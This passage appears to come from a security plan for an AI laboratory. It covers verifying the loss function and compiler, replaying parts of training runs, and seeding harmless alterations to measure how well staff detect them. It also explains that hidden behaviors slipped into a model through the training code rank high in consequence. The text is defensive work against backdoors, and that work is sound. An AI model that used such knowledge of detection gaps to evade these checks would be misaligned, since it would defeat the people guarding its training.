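6. Compare the loss function with separately written code, repeat short sections of training runs, and review the compiler.
7. Plant harmless alterations several times a year and record how many staff find, and how quickly.

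Checks on training come sixth, even though a hidden behavior ranks second for consequence, because they are expensive, nobody has shown how well they work on a frontier model, and the first step already closes many routes to the training code. The laboratory should revise this order based on the results of the seventh step. For example, if staff catch altered packages but miss an altered loss function, it should assign its next engineers to the training checks.
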